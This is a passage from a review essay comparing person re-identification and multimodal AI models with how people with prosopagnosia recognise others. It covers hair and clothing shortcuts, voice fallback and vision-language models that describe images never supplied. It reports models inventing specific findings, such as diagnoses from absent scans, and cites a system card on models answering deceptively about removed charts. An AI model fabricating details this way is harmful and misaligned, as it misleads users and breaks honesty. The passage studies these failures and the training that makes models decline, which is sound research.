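He and Wan added this to CAL, the 2022 method for coping with changes of clothes. They also blacked out random parts of the clothing during training, and rewarded the network for attending to the face and limbs while penalising it for attending to hair. The table gives rank-1 accuracy when people have changed clothes.

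| Training | PRCC | VC-Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| CAL | 55.2% | 81.4% |
| With synthetic hairstyles | 61.0% | 84.9% |
| With partly erased clothing | 56.7% | 82.4% |
| With guided attention | 57.7% | 82.2% |
| With all three | 65.1% | 87.1% |

The synthetic hairstyles helped more than either of the other changes. But these tests measure how well models recognize people who change clothes, and the people in them mostly keep the same hair. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) report in *Long-Term Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* that hairstyles barely change in PRCC. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2020) made VC-Clothes with characters from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. They changed only the clothes, and in *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* they list hairstyle among the features that a model should use to identify the characters.

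On LTCC, the full method improved rank-1 accuracy only from 40.1% to 41.6%. Qian and colleagues collected this dataset over two months in an office building, and it includes occasional changes of hairstyle. If the synthetic hairstyles helped by making the model robust to haircuts, the gains should be largest where people's hair changes, so this limited evidence gives He and Wan's explanation little support. It does not refute the explanation, because LTCC differs from PRCC in many other ways, including the number of cameras.

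The extra pictures might have helped for other reasons. Hair looks different from the front and the back even when the style stays the same, so a model that relies less on hair may match people better across camera angles. More varied training pictures can also improve a network in general. Partly erasing the clothes, which leaves the hair unchanged, still added 1.5 points on PRCC. Adding the same number of pictures with some other part of the person altered would be a useful comparison.

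The pasting step also limits how much the hair can change. In He and Wan's formula, the new hair fills only the area the old hair covered, so the hair can get shorter but not extend beyond its original outline. This has the advantage of leaving the face untouched.

He and Wan describe their work as the first to deal explicitly with hairstyle bias. Liang and Rawat had already grouped hairstyle with clothing, posture and background as features that do not identify a person, and had trained a model to separate these from features that do. But neither paper shows that a model trained to ignore clothes relies on hair more than before.

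### Swapping the hair

A direct test would compare two versions of a model, one with ordinary training and one trained to ignore clothes. Experimenters would show both versions people with their own hair and with another candidate's hair, keeping everything else the same. If swapping the hair changed the log-odds by 1 unit in both versions, clothing had been outweighing hair, as the second shortcut mostly seems to have outweighed the first in UrbanCars. If the change was 1 unit in the ordinary version and 2 in the other, training the model to ignore clothes had made it give more weight to hair.

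It is difficult to swap the hair without changing anything else. *Mixed-Modality Dual Face-Hair Retrieval* (2026) found that hair-transfer programs, including HairFastGAN, often distort the person's identity and produce unrealistic hair. A model might then fail to recognise someone because the program had altered the face.

Developers of these programs do check for this. *Stable-Hair v2* (2025) uses a face recogniser to score how similar the pictures before and after a swap are. But if the recogniser uses hair, a lower score could be due to the new hairstyle rather than a damaged face. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) found that baldness, facial hair and the fullness of the hair all affected such scores, and that comparing African men and women with similar hairstyles removed about 75% of the difference in their rates of false matches. Hair affects the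 scores partly because it covers the face. Pasting the original face back after each swap, as He and Wan's formula does, would avoid most of the problem, and using photographs of people before and after a real haircut would avoid the need for the software.

For *DeepChange*, Xu and Zhu (2021) recorded 1,121 people with 17 outdoor cameras over 12 months, and often saw clothes and hairstyles change together. This makes the dataset a realistic test, but when both have changed, it is unclear which change caused a failed match. Separating the two effects would also require pictures of people with new hair and the same coat. Xu and Zhu also blurred the faces, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model would turn to the face instead.

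### Giving the model the shortcut

The opposite approach is to supply the shortcut during training so that the model does not have to learn it. *Preventing Shortcuts in Adapter Training via Providing the Shortcuts* (Goyal, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this with image generators. It uses an adapter, a small network added to an otherwise fixed generator, to put a particular person into new pictures. An adapter usually learns by reconstructing a photograph from a copy of it. It should learn only who the person is, but copying the pose and expression also makes the reconstruction more accurate. If the person is smiling in the photograph, the generator may then draw a smile even when the user asks for a snarl.

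Goyal and colleagues gave the generator the pose and expression through a separate module during training, so the adapter could no longer improve the reconstruction by learning to copy them. After training, they removed the module so that the user's text would control both. The table compares the results with those of the same adapter trained in the usual way.

| Measure | Usual training | Pose and expression supplied |
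|---|---|---|
| Error in head angle (lower is better) | 16.1° | 12.7° |
| Match to intended expression (higher is better) | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Face similarity to the person (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.712 |

The adapter copied less of the original pose and expression, and the likeness hardly changed. Gradient starvation, in which learning an easy cue keeps a model from learning others, is useful here because it keeps the adapter from learning what its developers wanted to leave out.

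The method removes only the shortcuts that researchers supply. In one example, the background was still wrong when the researchers supplied only the pose, and the pose was slightly off when they supplied only the background. Both came out right only when they supplied both. They tested the method on one fairly simple type of adapter.

It is also harder to see how it would work for recognising people. A pose reveals little about who someone is, so an adapter that receives the pose still has to learn the person's identity, whereas a coat alone may be enough to identify them. Suppose a separate module supplies the evidence from clothing while a recognition model is trained, and each person in the training pictures always wears the same outfit. The module would then give nearly all the right answers, and the model would have little need to learn about faces or build. The training data would need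 to include people who change clothes, because only then would the module make mistakes for the model to correct.

### How people change cues

People can change which cues they use as they try to recognise others. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), an experiment at the University of Notre Dame, some of the 104 participants rejected genuine photographs of a suspect because the hairstyle was different. Their comments suggested that they relied on hair mainly early on, before they developed better ways of comparing faces. This observation was informal, and the study did not select people with face blindness, but it fits what Lowes and colleagues heard from people with the condition, many of whom switch strategies when one fails.

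The re-identification models discussed here do not learn from their mistakes once they are in use. If one of them confuses two people in matching jackets, it will keep confusing them until an engineer notices, works out which cue is to blame and retrains it. That retraining is relearning, as defined earlier, rather than fallback. The nearest equivalent to a person changing cues after an error occurred between the first and second passes of ordinary training on UrbanCars, when each wrong answer was used to correct the model.

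People can also be more selective about which cues they ignore. The survey participant who mixed up the two mothers could stop relying on their red jackets and still recognise someone else by an unusual hat. SUBG and the synthetic hairstyles reduce a cue's influence for everyone, including someone whose hair has been the same for 20 years.

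## Can a model identify someone by voice, movement, belongings or a description?

Face, hair and clothing all appear in the same picture, so it is hard to remove one without disturbing the others. A voice is separate from the picture, so an experimenter can remove the face completely without changing the voice, as happens when a friend phones.

Researchers used to design systems that combine faces and voices on the assumption that both would always be available. Farhadipour, Chapariniya and colleagues (2024) made this assumption in *Comparative Analysis of Modality Fusion Approaches for Audio-Visual Person Identification and Verification*, where they trained a system to tell 118 speakers apart. It got 98.3% right, compared with 96.0% for a network that used only faces and 72.7% for one that used only voices. The researchers never removed the face from the combined system, so these figures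 can't show how it would do without one.

### A system built to switch

A year later, some of the same researchers built a system designed to work when channels are missing. *Adaptive Multimodal Person Recognition* (Farhadipour, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) used webcam recordings from the CANDOR collection, in which 1,429 people talk with someone they have just met. The system has three encoders, networks that each turn one channel into an embedding. One takes the best single image of the face, another takes the voice, and the third takes 16 frames spread evenly over the clip and is meant to pick up upper-body motion.

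For each channel, the system gives every candidate a score and estimates its own confidence, between 0 and 1. It then combines the channels as

P = (c_f² p_f + c_m² p_m + c_v² p_v) / (c_f² + c_m² + c_v²),

where each p is a candidate's score from the face, motion or voice, and each c is the confidence in that channel. Suppose the confidences are 0.9 for the face, 0.3 for motion and 0.6 for the voice. Their squares are 0.81, 0.09 and 0.36, so the face contributes 64% of the total, motion 7% and the voice 29%. If someone then covers the face and its confidence drops to 0.1, the shares become 2%, 20% and 78%.

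The voice's share rose from 29% to 78%, but its confidence stayed at 0.6 because the system calculates each channel's confidence from that channel alone. As with cosine similarity, dividing by the sum doesn't affect the ranking either. In this part of the system, the face stops counting and the voice keeps its weight, which is standing reliance. A second part takes all three embeddings together and learns which features to let through, so a missing face could change how much the voice counts there. The system averages the two parts and adds a small correction. Farhadipour and colleagues measured the accuracy of the whole system, which doesn't show how far the second part shifts towards the voice.

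To prepare the system for missing channels, the researchers randomly switched off 20% of the features during training, and sometimes set some or all of a channel's features to zero. The table shows how often the finished system identified the right person. "One session" means the person appears in a single recorded conversation, and "several sessions" means two or more.

| Channels | One session | Several sessions | Everyone |
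|---|---|---|---|
| Face, voice and motion | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Face and voice | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Face and motion | 99.7% | 96.7% | 97.4% |
| Voice and motion | 98.7% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Face | 99.2% | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| Voice | 97.5% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Motion | 99.8% | 65.8% | 73.5% |

The system still identifies people well without the face, but losing the face does not make it better at recognizing voices, since a network trained on voices alone scored 97.3%. Tsantani and Cook similarly found that people with prosopagnosia recognize voices as well as other people do, but no better.

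A model can identify someone by voice alone as well as by face, so it doesn't rely mainly on faces. Voices are a much weaker cue than faces for people, so a person who loses face recognition is worse off than a model that does.

Keeping an extra channel sometimes lowered accuracy. Voice alone was right 96.1% of the time, and adding motion lowered that to 95.0%. All of the loss comes from people with several sessions, for whom the motion channel is often wrong. The confidence scores should have reduced the motion channel's influence in those cases, but evidently not by enough.

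Farhadipour and colleagues also removed the system's components one after another. Removing the confidence scores lowered accuracy the most, from 96.7% to 89.9% with all three channels. They then removed the noise and masking used in training, which lowered accuracy by another 3.4 points with all three channels and by 3.5 to 4.5 points with only one. So the masking helped nearly as much when no channel was missing. It may have worked mainly by keeping the network from memorising its training data, and only partly by teaching it to do without a channel.

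### Practice at losing the face

*Learning Speaker Identity Beyond Language and Modality Constraints* (Moscati, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on training. It reports the results of POLY-SIM 2026, a competition in which systems had to identify 70 speakers. The training examples paired a face with a clip of the person speaking English. In the tests, the face was sometimes missing and the person sometimes spoke Urdu.

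| System | English, face and voice | English, voice only | Urdu, face and voice | Urdu, voice only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 98.8% | 52.5% | 98.3% | 43.9% |
| MaskedFOP (first place) | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| MRAF (second place) | 100.0% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The baseline performs very well when the face is visible, but without it, it gets about half of the English clips wrong. The voices were clear enough, because the other two systems identified nearly everyone from the same kind of voice features. The baseline's training had never required it to make proper use of those features.

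Gradient starvation would explain this, with the face as the easy cue. In *MaskedFOP*, Elkhouzari, Iraqi and Mekouar (2026) addressed the problem by hiding the face in a random half of the training examples. On those examples, only the voice part of the network learns, and it has to produce an answer alone. The general technique, called modality dropout, is older than the competition.

The winning scores somewhat overstate how well MaskedFOP identifies people by voice alone. The system first identified the people in the test recordings that included faces, then used those recordings to build a profile of each person's voice. It then matched the voice-only clips to these profiles. Before Elkhouzari and colleagues added this step, the system averaged 90.7% over the four tests. If it was close to perfect with faces, it must have been right a little over 80% of the time without them, which is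 still far above the baseline. A person with prosopagnosia could not use this method, because it depends on recognising faces first.

Moscati and colleagues say the entrants beat the baseline because they used the test recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because *Missing-Token Prompted Reliability-Aware Fusion for Robust Polyglot Speaker Identification* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes no such step in its system, MRAF. In 20% of its training examples, MRAF received only the voice, and it learned to make its voice-only answers resemble those it gave with both voice and face. Training only on complete examples made it less accurate when the face was missing, while too many voice-only examples weakened its use of the face.

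MRAF also comes closer to falling back on the voice than the three-channel system does. It estimates the reliability of the face (r_f) and the voice (r_v), then multiplies the voice's features by r_v / (r_f + r_v). With reliabilities of 0.9 for the face and 0.6 for the voice, the multiplier is 0.4. When the face is missing, the system sets r_f to zero and the multiplier rises to 1, so the later layers receive a stronger signal from the voice. Representing the missing face with a learned placeholder instead of a row of zeros made little difference, improving results by about 0.3 points at most.

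Systems that switch well from the face to another cue are therefore ones that engineers trained to do so, including the system in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range*, which switches to gait and body shape.

### Movement or the room behind it?

In the CANDOR recordings, a network trained only on motion identified people with one session 99.9% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the face and 98.5% for the voice. For people with several sessions, motion's accuracy was only 68.5%, while the face and voice stayed near 97%. Farhadipour and colleagues conclude that motion is highly informative within a session and a useful supplement across sessions.

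The data split suggests another explanation. For people with only one session, the training and test clips come from the same conversation, with the same clothes, room, camera and distance from the camera. People with two or more sessions have a separate one for testing. A network could do very well on the first group by learning what the room looks like.

The design of the motion encoder makes this more likely. Unlike the face encoder, it takes video frames that are not cropped tightly to the face. It uses 16 frames from each clip of 4 to 16 seconds, so the frames are between a quarter of a second and a second apart, too far apart to follow a quick gesture. The encoder is TimeSformer, a network that encodes more information about still appearance than about movement, according to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023). Farhadipour and colleagues mention camera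 angle, surroundings and changes in how people speak as possible reasons for the drop.

Even 68.5% is a very high score with 1,429 candidates, but it isn't clear that movement produced it. The frames show the face, and people may have sat at the same desk for every conversation. Giving the network 16 copies of a single frame would show how well it identifies people without movement, and blanking out the person would show how well it does from the background alone.

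Chapariniya, Vuković and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Appearance*, removed clothes and background from the same collection by reducing each person to 133 points marking the joints, hands and face. They trained networks to identify 114 people by the positions of those points. The best combination was right 98.0% of the time, so a network can do well within a session without information about clothing or background.

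Recognition may not need much movement either. A network that analysed each frame separately was 95.7% accurate, while one that followed the points over time was 93.9% accurate. Adding the speed of each point to a simpler version of the second network lowered its accuracy from 82.2% to 75.0%. Posture seems to matter more than motion, and since 68 of the points are on the face, facial proportions may matter too. Chapariniya and colleagues again took the training and test clips from one session per person, so the way someone happened to be sitting that day could have helped. All 114 people had recorded other sessions, and testing on those would have shown whether it did.

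Virtual reality isolates movement better, because a headset and hand controllers record it without any picture of the person. Accuracy still falls over time. *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time* (2023) lists earlier experiments that reached 98% accuracy with sessions 30 seconds apart, 63% with at least three days between them and 42% after a week. The experiments differed in other ways, and in one that tested delay directly, accuracy fell over 7 to 18 months but not over a few days. But some of the difference between sessions seems to come from how people move, as well as from their clothes and rooms.

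A model can identify people by their movement on different days if they are doing the same thing. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023) identified more than 50,000 people repeating the same kind of activity, with training and test data nearly always from separate days. The paper argues that simple measurements such as height and arm length are enough to distinguish tens or even hundreds of people, but not 50,000. Movement features provided most of the information its model used.

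People with prosopagnosia also get little help from gait when everyone is seated, so a webcam conversation is a poor test of whether gait aids recognition.

### Voices and general-purpose models

These systems can only identify people, whereas general-purpose models that accept sound can discuss a recording in detail. In *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs*, Thebaud, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether six of these general-purpose models could tell if two recordings had the same speaker. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects matching ones. Guessing would give an equal error rate of 50%.

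Among the general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o audio model had the lowest error rate on the standard list of voice pairs, at 22.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 45.1%, which is close to guessing. A dedicated voice recogniser had an error rate of 0.9%.

The models were much better at describing voices. GPT-4o named the speaker's gender correctly in 97% of the cases where it gave one, and Gemini 3 Flash in 92%. Both usually got the accent right. Gender and accent rule out many strangers but can't separate two American men. GPT-4o relied largely on such traits to recognise people, and its error rate rose to 38.9% on a harder list where both speakers in each pair were of the same gender.

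The test may understate the models' ability. Its instructions told them to begin by listing traits such as gender, accent and tone, which encourages comparing voices by those traits. The models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and none used more than 16 different values. Still, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, also found limited ability without special training. A modest amount of training improved their models substantially, but they still performed worse than conventional systems.

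Thebaud and colleagues gave a small language model the embeddings from the dedicated recogniser. When they trained only the connection between the two, the language model's error rate was between 4% and 7%, depending on the list. When they also adjusted the language model, the error rate fell to between 1% and 2%. The embeddings were the same in both cases, so the language model had to learn how to use them.

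### Recognising a housemate from a list

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can try to recognise someone from photographs or from a written description. One supermarket worker with prosopagnosia kept descriptions of this kind in a spreadsheet of colleagues' hair and hobbies. *Personal Visual Context Learning in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Baid and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs with written descriptions in Personal-VCL-Bench, a set of tests for future assistants in smart glasses.

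The recordings come from six people who lived together for several days wearing cameras on their heads. For the simplest test, Xue and colleagues chose about five clear pictures of each of five housemates from the first day. They then showed a model a picture from the sixth or seventh day and asked whether a named housemate was in it. In the other version, the model first described the reference pictures, with instructions to cover hair, clothing, accessories, body type and anything else distinctive. It then answered using only that description.

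The table shows the results for seven models, along with results from a harder test in which the model has to work out who is wearing the camera. Guessing would score 50% on all three tests.

| Model | Housemate, from pictures | Housemate, from descriptions | Camera wearer, from videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8% | 73.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.0% | 81.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85.8% | 70.3% | 62.5% |
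| Qwen3-VL-8B | 85.3% | 62.8% | 50.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80.5% | 75.8% | 50.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 75.8% | 78.0% | 55.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.5% | 59.5% | 49.8% |

For some models, a written description worked nearly as well as the pictures. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 6 points lower with the description, and Gemma 4 scored slightly higher. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 15 points and the smaller Qwen model lost more than 22, so the pictures contain information that these models can use but their descriptions leave out.

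People in a household are also easy to identify from a list of features, because "long hair and round glasses" may fit only one of six people. Laboratory tests of face recognition can be easy for the same reason. The housemates had probably changed their clothes by the sixth day, so the clothing in a description may have misled the models. Xue and colleagues did not test hair, clothes and accessories separately, so the scores don't show which of them helped the models identify people.

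In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why models do so well with words. They showed models a face and asked which of four other pictures showed the same person. Some faces belonged to celebrities the model could name, and others to people who do not exist. Qwen3-VL-8B matched 84% of the celebrities and 66% of the nonexistent people. The smallest Qwen model matched 77% and 41%.

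Shahgir and colleagues then compared the faces using the numbers the network computes for each part of the picture. By that measure, the smallest model had enough information to match 71% of the strangers, 30 points more than it matched in its answers. The researchers argue that these models turn images into words and compare the words. A celebrity's name identifies one person, while a stranger gets a vague description that may fit the other faces equally well. The celebrities were also easier to match using the network's internal numbers, so names explain only part of the difference.

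This looks much like piecemeal recognition, but the cause is different. In many people with prosopagnosia, the visual system does not describe the face well enough, whereas these models have more detail than they use.

### Who is wearing the camera?

The test in the last column of the table comes closest to recognising someone by their belongings and habits. A model watches five clips from a camera worn by one person during an everyday activity, then decides whether the same person filmed a sixth. The wearer's face is out of view. In about half of the cases, someone else filmed the sixth clip while doing the same activity in the same flat, and the instructions include a warning that a matching flat, housemates or activity doesn't prove that the wearer is the same. That leaves the wearer's hands, sleeves, jewellery, phone and way of moving as clues.

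Most of the models did little better than guessing, although they could detect such details. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash was asked whether a particular bottle, chair or other object belonging to the user appeared in a video, and it was right 82% of the time. Those videos came from a different collection, and the question specified which object to look for. In the camera-wearer test, the model had to work out for itself that a detail such as a phone case was worth remembering, and it scored 56%.

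Xue and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 55.7% to 72.8% without any further training. The model went through the reference clips one at a time, noted distinctive cues in appearance, belongings and behaviour, and merged the notes as it went. Each note was linked to its source frames. When a new clip arrived, the model read the notes and retrieved the frames for any that seemed relevant. It scored 55.3% with the notes alone and 67.9% when shown every linked frame at once.

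The reference clips were the same throughout, so the model already had the cues, but it could use them only after someone had organised the task for it. Many of the people Lowes and colleagues surveyed have worked out this kind of organisation for themselves, over years of learning which cues last. Other models gained less from the notes. Gemma 4 gained 6 points and GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, gained 2.

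People who tried 90 of the questions got 84% right, excluding ambiguous cases. They said they relied mainly on belongings in 46% of cases, on appearance in 42% and on behaviour in 12%. Of the notes Gemini 3 Flash called decisive, 79% were about appearance, 15% about belongings and 6% about behaviour. It mostly went by what the wearer's hands and clothes looked like. These figures are not very close to the human ones, although Xue and colleagues write that the models' choices closely mirror people's.

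In one mistake that would be familiar to people with prosopagnosia, a model wrongly identified someone by a bracelet. It had a note describing the wearer's bracelet and saw a bracelet in the new clip, but it did not retrieve the note's accompanying frame, which showed a different bracelet.

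## Does the system notice that its main source is missing?

Checking the stored picture of the bracelet would have exposed that mistake, but the model answered without checking. People with prosopagnosia often hesitate when they aren't sure who is talking to them. They can wait for a clue, give a vague answer or ask. We can judge whether a model has noticed the problem only from its output, by whether it mentions that the picture is missing or unsuitable, declines to answer, or at least answers with less confidence.

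All 29 people Lowes and colleagues surveyed knew that they struggled to recognise others. Most went many years without knowing that the condition existed, and they often blamed their difficulty on a personal failing. Some were in their forties or sixties when they found out. About a fifth had not told even their immediate family, and only 24% had told their manager.

All 29 had contacted researchers about the problem, so they were already aware of it. The survey therefore shows what people do when they know they have prosopagnosia, but not how many have it without knowing.

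### How well do people know their own ability?

Lowes and colleagues used a questionnaire called the PI20 to select participants. Its 20 statements describe experiences such as having to warn new people that one is "bad with faces", or having trouble recognizing people when they wear hats or change their hairstyle. Scores run from 20 to 100, and a score of 65 or more suggests prosopagnosia.

In *The Twenty Item Prosopagnosia Index (PI20) provides meaningful evidence*, Tsantani, Vestner and Cook (2021) gave the questionnaire to 384 people, who then took two versions of the Cambridge Face Memory Test.

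| | 65 or more on the PI20 (159 people) | Under 65 (225 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, original test | 60% | 75% |
| Average accuracy, Australian version | 65% | 76% |
| Scored below 60% on the original test | 53% | 18% |
| Scored below 55% on both tests | 14% | 0.4% |

The groups clearly differ, but they also overlap. Nearly half of those who reported severe difficulties scored 60% or more on the original test. Within each group, people's questionnaire scores were only weakly related to their test scores, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.36. (They are negative because a high PI20 score means more difficulty.)

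Tsantani and colleagues argue that this is enough for the questionnaire's purpose. People rarely learn from daily life whether they are slightly above or below average with faces, but those who can't recognise their friends are often embarrassed by it. Of the 159 high scorers, 146 had come through a website for people with face recognition problems, so most had probably already thought about their difficulties.

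Kramer and Tree (2023) are more sceptical in *Investigating people’s metacognitive insight into their own face abilities*. They take a correlation of −0.39 between the PI20 and the Cambridge test from earlier research and work out what it means for individuals. When people are divided into thirds on each measure, only about half of those in the top or bottom third on one fall in the matching third on the other, compared with one in three by chance.

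Researchers also disagree about whether people with low or high ability judge their own face recognition more accurately than others do. *Associations between self-reported and objective face recognition abilities* (Estudillo and Wong, 2021) found that self-reports matched test scores only in those two groups, but Kramer and Tree say later work showed this to be an artefact of the analysis. That doesn't refute Tsantani and colleagues, who compared whole groups and claim only that people can tell whether they have a serious problem.

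Poor agreement could also result from flaws in the tests. As noted earlier, about half of the people who report lifelong problems with faces show no deficit by the usual criteria. *A new approach to diagnosing and researching developmental prosopagnosia* reports that in interviews these people seem no different from those who do show a deficit, and that as a group they are impaired too, although some researchers have concluded that they misjudge themselves.

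Burns and Towler (2026), in *Face Identity Tests and Inclusion Criteria in Self-Identified Acquired Prosopagnosia*, found much the same in 14 people who reported losing their face recognition after a stroke or brain injury. Five of the 11 who took the Cambridge test scored too high to count as impaired, but only two of the 14 did on a test with famous faces. Burns and Towler point out that someone who drops from one standard deviation above average to one below after a stroke has lost a great deal and would notice, but still scores in the normal range. People with acquired prosopagnosia can compare their face recognition with how it used to be, which people with the lifelong form cannot do. However, all 14 had volunteered because of their difficulties, and Burns and Towler did not verify their diagnoses from clinical records.

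People can know that they are bad with faces without noticing that they have just mistaken a stranger for a friend. *Face matching and metacognition* cites several studies in which people were, on average, more confident in their correct answers about faces than in their wrong ones. Kramer and Tree add that people who match faces well are better at judging which of their answers are right. If that also holds in prosopagnosia, the people who make the most mistakes are the worst at noticing them. For example, the participant who mixed up two mothers in matching red jackets did so for some time without noticing.

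### Describing pictures that were never supplied

Vision-language models often answer questions about a picture without mentioning that it is missing. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, in 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, newspapers and crowds, and sent them to models without attaching any pictures. They counted an answer as a "mirage" if it mentioned neither a missing image nor any uncertainty. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

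The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to name the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. GPT-5 also wrote a full report describing a chest X-ray as normal.

Asadi and colleagues found more alarming inventions when they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image. Overall, diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanoma were among the most frequent diagnoses. The request stated that one image was attached, however, so the model was also given false information.

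The prompt's wording made a large difference. When it included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Models noticed the missing picture more often in the companies' own chat products than when programs called them directly, but adding a line that said there was one attachment brought the mirages back at similar rates.

### How much accuracy survives without the picture?

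Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard sets of visual questions, with and without the pictures. On average, a model's accuracy without the pictures was 70–80% of its accuracy with them.

Lucky guesses inflate that figure. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the pictures and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But guessing among the five options would get about 20% right. Measured from that baseline, GPT-5.1 kept 23.8 of 41.5 points, or 57%. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would get about 50% right, which is two thirds of the accuracy of a model that scored 75%.

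High accuracy without pictures also doesn't prove that a model failed to notice they were missing. For the multiple-choice medical and science questions, the instructions required the model to select exactly one answer, so it had little opportunity to say that the picture was missing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such wording on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It produced mirages for 45% of blank or wrong pictures under ordinary instructions, and for 90% when the researchers told it to answer directly. The 200 open questions are therefore better evidence of whether a model notices missing pictures than the accuracy scores.

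The scores do show that the answers to many questions can be guessed from the wording. Asadi and colleagues demonstrated this with a "super-guesser", a small language model that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned regularities in how the questions and answers were written, which is a shortcut in the sense used earlier. The larger models may not use the same regularities, because the super-guesser was trained specifically on this collection.

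### Why a warning made GPT-5.1 less accurate

In another test, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three sets of questions. One set covered 30 subjects, and the model did better without the warning in 23 of them, better with it in five, and equally well in two.

They suggest that the warning makes the model more cautious, so it reasons openly from the question, for instance by choosing the most common diagnosis. Without the warning, it answers as it would with a picture and keeps using less obvious patterns it learned in training. Telling Gemini 3 Pro the name of the question set raised its accuracy, which supports the idea that such patterns matter.

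The explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody looked inside the model. The warning also asked GPT-5.1 to write a reason for its answer, which may have changed how it answered. Still, GPT-5.1 did not fall back on the text as a person would be expected to. Someone who knows that a face is hidden can listen harder to the voice, but GPT-5.1 made worse use of the text after it was warned that it had nothing else.

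Another result suggests that models rely on the text even when they have the picture. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left 240 of the 1,042. With the pictures restored, GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of these right, which is worse than guessing. This is partly because the selection kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. But misleading wording should have mattered less if GPT-5.1 had relied mainly on the picture. Some of the remaining questions may also be very hard.

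### Newer models

OpenAI had tried to fix this problem before *Mirage* appeared. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company gave the model tasks that were missing something essential, such as an image, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. OpenAI then tested it on questions about charts with the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3.

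The 9% rate is hard to reconcile with the confident descriptions that Asadi and colleagues got from GPT-5 seven months later. They asked about many things besides charts and judged the answers differently. The training may have worked well for the kinds of requests it covered and less well for others.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than those in *Mirage* though no longer the latest. They asked each question in four versions, with the correct picture, another picture of the same kind, a picture of a different kind, or a blank. When the picture was unsuitable, the models still answered 76–100% of the time. That is 57–75% of all cases, because three quarters of the cases had an unsuitable picture.

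Some of these models could tell that a picture was unsuitable when asked. When instructed to classify the picture before answering, the more capable models corrected part of their behaviour, while the weaker ones still accepted nearly everything. Qwen2.5-VL-72B classified 89% of the cases correctly. Larger models also do better without such instructions. Ahmed and colleagues found that the mirage rate in the same family fell from 45% in the smallest version they tested to 28% in the largest.

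### Why training lets a model ignore the picture

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the way these models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. The usual penalty, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. A model that ignores the picture can do no better than learn how often each answer follows each question. On average, its extra loss compared with the best model that uses the picture is

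extra loss = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, Q the question and V the picture. H measures the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the model has the information after the bar. The difference is the amount of information the picture adds to the question.

Suppose the question is always "Is there a fracture?" and the X-ray always shows the answer. A model that reads the X-ray perfectly has a loss of 0. If half the patients have a fracture, a model that ignores the X-ray has an average loss of 0.69. If only one in ten has a fracture, that model can give "no" a probability of 90%, and its average loss is 0.33. With one in a hundred, the loss is 0.06, so learning to read the X-ray can lower it only slightly.

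The language part of these systems has also had a great deal of training before it receives any pictures. Ahmed and colleagues argue that gradient starvation then limits what the visual part learns.

Ahmed and colleagues also argue that if every training question comes with a suitable picture, no example shows the model what to do without one. They propose that it then fills the gap with the kind of picture that usually accompanies such a question. Doctors and websites tend to keep pictures that show something noteworthy, which would explain why so many of the invented scans showed disease.

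Their experiments support this second part better than the first. In one, they trained the visual connection to pick the correct picture for a question from several wrong ones, but did not teach the model to decline. Mirages rose from 45% to 73% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so getting better at linking pictures to questions did not make the model object when the picture was wrong.

### Training a model to decline

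The full method adds the missing examples. The model receives each question four times: with its correct picture, a black image, another picture of the same kind and a picture of a different kind. It learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. Ahmed and colleagues applied this to ten models, three of them more than once with different random starting points. Mirage rates fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%.

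For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the results were:

| Picture | Mirages before | Mirages after |
|---|---|---|
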